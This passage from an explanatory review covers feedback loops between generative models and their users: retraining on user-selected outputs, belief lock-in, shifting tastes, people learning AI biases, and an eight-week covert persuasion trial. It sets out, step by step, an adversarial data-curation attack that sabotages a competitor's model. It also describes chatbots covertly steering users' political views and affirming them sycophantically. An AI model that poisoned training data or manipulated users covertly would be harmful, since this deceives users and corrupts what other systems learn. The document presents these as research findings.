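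Zhao and colleagues also show that without original data, two equally popular types keep their shares indefinitely, but if people come to like one even slightly more, it eventually takes over completely. With original data in every round, a small difference in taste has only a small effect. All these calculations hold each person's taste fixed, whereas *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models tastes that change.

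### Deliberate manipulation

Anyone who can influence which outputs people select can also influence the next model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that hires people to sabotage a competitor in this way:

1. The attacker shows the competitor's outputs to its own users and learns which ones they prefer.
2. Software works out which of these choices to reverse, within a limited budget, so that the altered choices pull against people's real tastes.
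3. The hired users make the altered choices on the competitor's service.
4. The competitor trains on them along with its real users' choices.

Wei and Zhang prove that the competitor's model still improves if the hired users' choices are positively correlated with what real users like. Careless or random selections therefore slow the improvement but do not reverse it. If the correlation is negative, this guarantee no longer holds, and the model may drift away from what users want. They report that their attacks worked in experiments on artificial and real-world datasets. These experiments do not show that any company has tried such an attack.

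In the running example, suppose the hired users always reject the favoured type. Wei and Zhang's formula for many candidates then gives these results:

| Selections made by hired users | Final share, no original data | Final share, half original data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% |
| One in five | 40% | 12% |
| One in three | 0% | 10% |

If a model is retrained without original data, people who make a third of the selections can eliminate the type of output that everyone else prefers. On a service with millions of users, making that many selections would take a very large number of hired people. It would take far fewer on a new service, or for a subject that few people ask about.

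Wei and Zhang warn that adding original data is not a sufficient defence. Their proof shows that the model is no longer guaranteed to improve, but not that it must get worse. In the example, original data prevents the worst outcome because the favoured type makes up 10% of half the training set, so its overall share cannot fall below 5%. But original data also limits how much the model can learn from honest users. A company that wants to learn more from its users must therefore find another way to detect manipulated choices, such as looking for accounts that consistently reject what most others like. That check could also remove people with unusual tastes.

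## Users who learn from the models they train

The calculations about selected outputs assumed that people's tastes stay the same from one model to the next. But people pick up views and tastes from what they read, including what chatbots write. A chatbot trained on users' messages may therefore be learning views and tastes that those users picked up from an earlier version.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this exchange can trap a population in a false belief. The chatbot learns what users think and repeats it to users, who take the answer as independent confirmation and grow more confident. The next version then learns from their greater confidence. Lock-in is the end state, in which one set of beliefs dominates, the alternatives have nearly vanished and new evidence changes few minds.

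### The same evidence counted twice

The hypothesis depends on a mistake that economists call correlation neglect, treating sources as independent when one has drawn on another. Suppose two gardeners each test the acidity of the soil in their shared plot once, and each result counts as one unit of evidence. A chatbot with no test of its own learns from both and reports a combined estimate based on two units. Each gardener adds these to their own unit and becomes as confident as if there had been three tests, when there were only two and they have counted their own twice. The chatbot then trains on both gardeners again, counts three units from each, and reports an estimate based on six. Each gardener adds those six to their original one and now counts seven.

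| Exchanges with the chatbot | Each gardener's confidence, full trust | Each gardener's confidence, half trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 2.0 |

In the last column, the chatbot gives half weight to each gardener's evidence, and the gardeners give half weight to the chatbot's. Their confidence then levels off at two units, which happens to be correct.

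### How much trust produces lock-in

In Qiu and colleagues' version, one chatbot and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number, and the users keep collecting evidence. Each round runs as follows:

1. Every user takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and averages it with their earlier ones.
2. The chatbot combines the users' current beliefs, giving each user's evidence a weight of λ₁. This weight describes how strongly the chatbot learns from people.
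3. Every user combines their own measurements with the chatbot's belief, giving its evidence a weight of λ₂. This weight describes how much people trust the chatbot.

Confidence is the precision of a belief (1 divided by its variance), and precisions add up:

user's new confidence = confidence from own measurements + λ₂ × chatbot's confidence

Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the echoed evidence by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements dominate, including any errors in them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users' beliefs then have zero probability of settling on the true value, but that they do settle on it if the product is 1 or less. In simulations with a product of 1.1, all 15 runs converged on a false value.

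The product is 2 for the gardeners with full trust. If they tested the soil again every round, each round's results would count about twice as much as the next round's. Even after a hundred rounds, they would feel almost certain, but their estimate would be no more accurate than the average of about three rounds of tests.

With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. They add that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. The condition is harder to meet if the chatbot averages its users' beliefs and is no more confident after hearing from 100 people than from one. In that case λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), so λ₂ must exceed 1, and people would have to trust the chatbot's evidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues did not measure either weight for a real chatbot.

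Lock-in might be avoidable if models kept track of where evidence came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that training a model to do this reduced the amplification in a simulated loop, without simply making the model ignore new evidence.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who average opinions instead of adding up evidence. Each person starts with one piece of information, then repeatedly listens to other people and to an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. The risk is that they reach a consensus that gives some groups' information too much weight. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably makes people learn better than they would without it across a range of plausible societies. If it updates more slowly, some weightings can. Separate AI systems, each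 trained on a local or specialist group, improve learning even when they update fast. Pooled feedback kept models from drifting apart politically in Törnberg and colleagues' simulation, but it also spreads one group's errors to everyone.

### Simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the equations with language models. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people who each held a short written opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. It also played an "authority" that read the group's opinions and advised each person. Each person then updated their view. The authority's weights never changed, so the simulation represents retraining only by giving the authority new opinions to read.

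In one run, a group discussed whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. Opinions started in two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. Groups discussing the other three topics also converged near one end of the scale.

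The instructions may have produced part of this result. They described the authority as an expert, set how much each simulated person should trust it, and required an unambiguous stance. The simulated people received no new evidence, and one model played every role, so its biases could have moved them all toward the same view. Running the same discussions without an authority would show how much of the convergence came from the loop.

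In an earlier design, simulated users and an AI tutor edited a shared knowledge base, which collapsed into a single topic. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed a limit that let the tutor see only the first 100 entries, which is another reason for caution.

Groups that include people may also keep more variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants repeatedly revised stories. Groups of only AI models lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and models balanced diversity and creativity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from another experiment that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed groups.

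### Measuring diversity in WildChat

To look for lock-in outside simulations, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. The data do not directly record beliefs, so the researchers looked for a shrinking range of concepts in users' messages as an early sign of lock-in.

A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all. Software then arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and general ones where branches meet. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For pairs of concepts drawn at random from users' messages, the diversity score is:

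diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of whole tree / size of smallest branch containing both]) / log(size of whole tree)

Suppose the tree holds a million concepts and every pair meets in a branch of 1,000 concepts. The ratio is 1,000, so the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The score would be 1 if all pairs were unrelated and 0 if all were identical.

The formula is very sensitive to repetition. If one concept makes up a tenth of all mentions, 1% of pairs will contain that concept twice. Even if every other pair is unrelated, the average ratio is then about 10,000, and the score falls from 1 to 0.33. A single popular subject can therefore lower the score sharply while most people's interests stay as broad as before.

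Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity fell over the year, and whether its trend turned downward when the site switched to a new model version. For the second test, they compared the slope just before and just after the switch. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden change in slope on that date suggests that the switch caused it.

| Test | Diversity of moral, political and religious concepts |
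|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the year | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 conversations over the year | Rose |
| Trend after each of three version changes | Turned downward every time |
| Heavy users' own conversations after version changes | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The researchers call this partial support. The long-term trends point in opposite directions, and the result for the last GPT-3.5 version depends on the measure of diversity, with one suggesting an increase. They are not yet certain why diversity fell after the switches.

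### Rival explanations for the drop in diversity

Diversity could have fallen because the site's users changed, with people who had broad interests leaving and others arriving to ask about one subject. Qiu and colleagues checked this by comparing the most active 1% of users with themselves over time, controlling for language, conversation length and other factors. After version changes, diversity fell on all six measures, significantly on two of them. A changing population is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, but the main version of this check covered only 181 people.

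The same users may also have brought different tasks over time. They could have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, which might partly explain the opposite trends for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Some "users" were probably programs sending the same request many times. The researchers removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, and the evidence for both hypotheses became stronger when they put these back. Any automated requests the filter missed could therefore have contributed to the main result.

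The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is the new version itself, which may differ in its skills, style and rules about what it refuses to discuss, as well as having newer training data. If it refuses more political questions, people will soon stop asking them, and diversity will fall without anyone learning a belief from the model. Because all of these changes arrive on the same day, researchers cannot tell from a bend in the trend which of them caused it.

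The score also counts subjects, not opinions. Two people who disagree about abortion may mention the same concepts. The analysis therefore cannot show that users' opinions converged, let alone that they converged on something false. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers for some people.

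### When tastes follow the model

The mathematics of retraining on selected outputs changes too if users' tastes can move. In the October 2026 model by Wei and colleagues, a list of numbers φ(x) describes the features of an output x, such as how much a picture looks like a cat or a plane. Another list, w, describes how much users like each feature. Each round has four steps:

- reward of x = w · φ(x), the sum of each feature multiplied by how much users like it
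- chance of picking x ∝ exp(τ × reward of x)
- new model = (1 − η) × original data + η × picked outputs
- new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the new model's output

Here τ is how selective people are, η is the share of selected AI outputs in the training data, and β is how quickly tastes follow the model. When β is zero, tastes are fixed, as in the earlier model, and the most popular type of output eventually takes over.

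If users' tastes change, a type that they initially like less can win. Suppose a generator makes 90% cats and 10% planes, but users initially like planes more (0.6, against 0.4 for cats). There is no original data, users choose from very many pictures, τ is 2, and β is 0.2.

| Round | Share of cats, fixed tastes | Share of cats, moving tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
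| 3 | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 55% | 96% |
| 10 | 14% | Almost 100% |

If users' tastes are fixed, planes gradually come to dominate the model's output. If their tastes change, users see so many cats that by the second round they slightly prefer them, and their choices then push the model further towards cats. A company that looked only at satisfaction in round 10 would find nothing wrong, because users are getting exactly what they now want.

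Wei and colleagues prove that, without original data, there is an end state for every type of output in which the model produces only that type and users' tastes match it. A type is certain to take over, which they call winner lock-in, if it starts with a large enough lead in both output and taste and no other type has the same features. What the first model tends to produce can therefore determine the outcome, which would depend on users' preferences if their tastes were fixed.

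With enough original data in each training set, the model and users' tastes always reach the same end state, wherever they start. When τ is 1, the proof guarantees this only if original data makes up more than 99.7% of each training set. Much less may be enough in practice, because the proof covers the worst case.

In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds. They simulated users with a formula based on an image classifier. Without original data, planes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% when the simulated users initially liked planes, and cats came to dominate when they initially liked cats. With 90% original photographs, all ten types of image stayed close to equally common in both cases.

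These experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes, because β was only 0.01. At that rate, about 82% of the original taste remains after 20 rounds, so a fixed-taste model would have behaved much the same. When the researchers raised β to 0.3, planes came to dominate the output more slowly, because the generator's early output was still varied and quickly made the simulated users less choosy. Tastes that follow the model can therefore delay the narrowing as well as reinforce it.

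A developer can also choose which original data to add. In one test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to remain at least 8% of the output. They missed this target when half of each training set was an even mix of original photographs. They met it when original photographs made up only a third of each set, because about 97% of those photographs showed the four types.

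The model leaves out boredom because it only lets tastes move towards what people see. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people came to find relationship-seeking chatbots less appealing over four weeks. Lock-in would be weaker if tastes wore off in this way.

### Learning a bias from an AI

Experiments show that people can learn an AI's bias without noticing. In the main experiment of *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

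The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If answers were random apart from a slight lean towards "sad", the best prediction would always be "sad". A network trained on such answers did predict "sad" every time, while one trained on otherwise accurate answers with the same 3-point lean kept the lean at 3 points.

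New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they answered first, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of 50 and 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for that group, so they must have learned the bias from its earlier answers. The original bias toward "more sad" was 3 points, compared with 15 points in the AI and 11 in the new participants by the last block.

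When other people's answers replaced the AI's, participants' bias did not grow. The label mattered as well as the answers:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

The effect was smaller when participants estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised people's estimates by 2 points. In a follow-up with more practice, participants' estimates were 5 points too high. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

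Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and 38% afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

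These experiments did not test how long the effects last. They also covered only one round of the loop, since the researchers did not train another AI on the newly biased participants' responses. Training one would be fairly easy with the faces task and would show whether the bias keeps growing.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Political opinions are harder to change than snap judgements about faces. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot,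 and participants in one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
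| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. A covert campaign on a subject such as abortion, which appeared in 0.04% of conversations, would have had even fewer chances.

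Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Passing remarks evidently also persuade less than sustained discussion. Even among people who received the covert arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift more.

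Participants were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the experiment. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with arranged conversations probably overstate the political risk, because a company cannot force its users to have such conversations. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they note that additional training can make a model more persuasive.

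### The strength of the human half of the loop

These results suggest that people's beliefs respond weakly to a chatbot's passing comments on politics. Even if the effect grew by another 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and none of it faded, it would take about 85 weeks to match the effect of one open conversation. Weekly surveys during the experiment gave no clear sign that the effect was building up.

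People respond more strongly when they discuss a subject directly. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with the same service. Participants whose chatbot was instructed to present social media more positively came away with attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more favorable than those who used a balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A provider that retrained within those three weeks would be using messages from people who still held some of the views its chatbot had encouraged.

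Velez and colleagues' result also does not measure the kind of influence lock-in requires. Their chatbot argued against what people believed, while a chatbot trained on users' approval is more likely to agree with them. To contribute to lock-in, it only has to make people more certain of what they already think. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single affirming conversation left people considerably more convinced that they were in the right than a disapproving one did. An eight-week trial comparing an agreeable chatbot, an ordinary one and no chatbot would be a more direct test, especially if it measured confidence as well as opinion.
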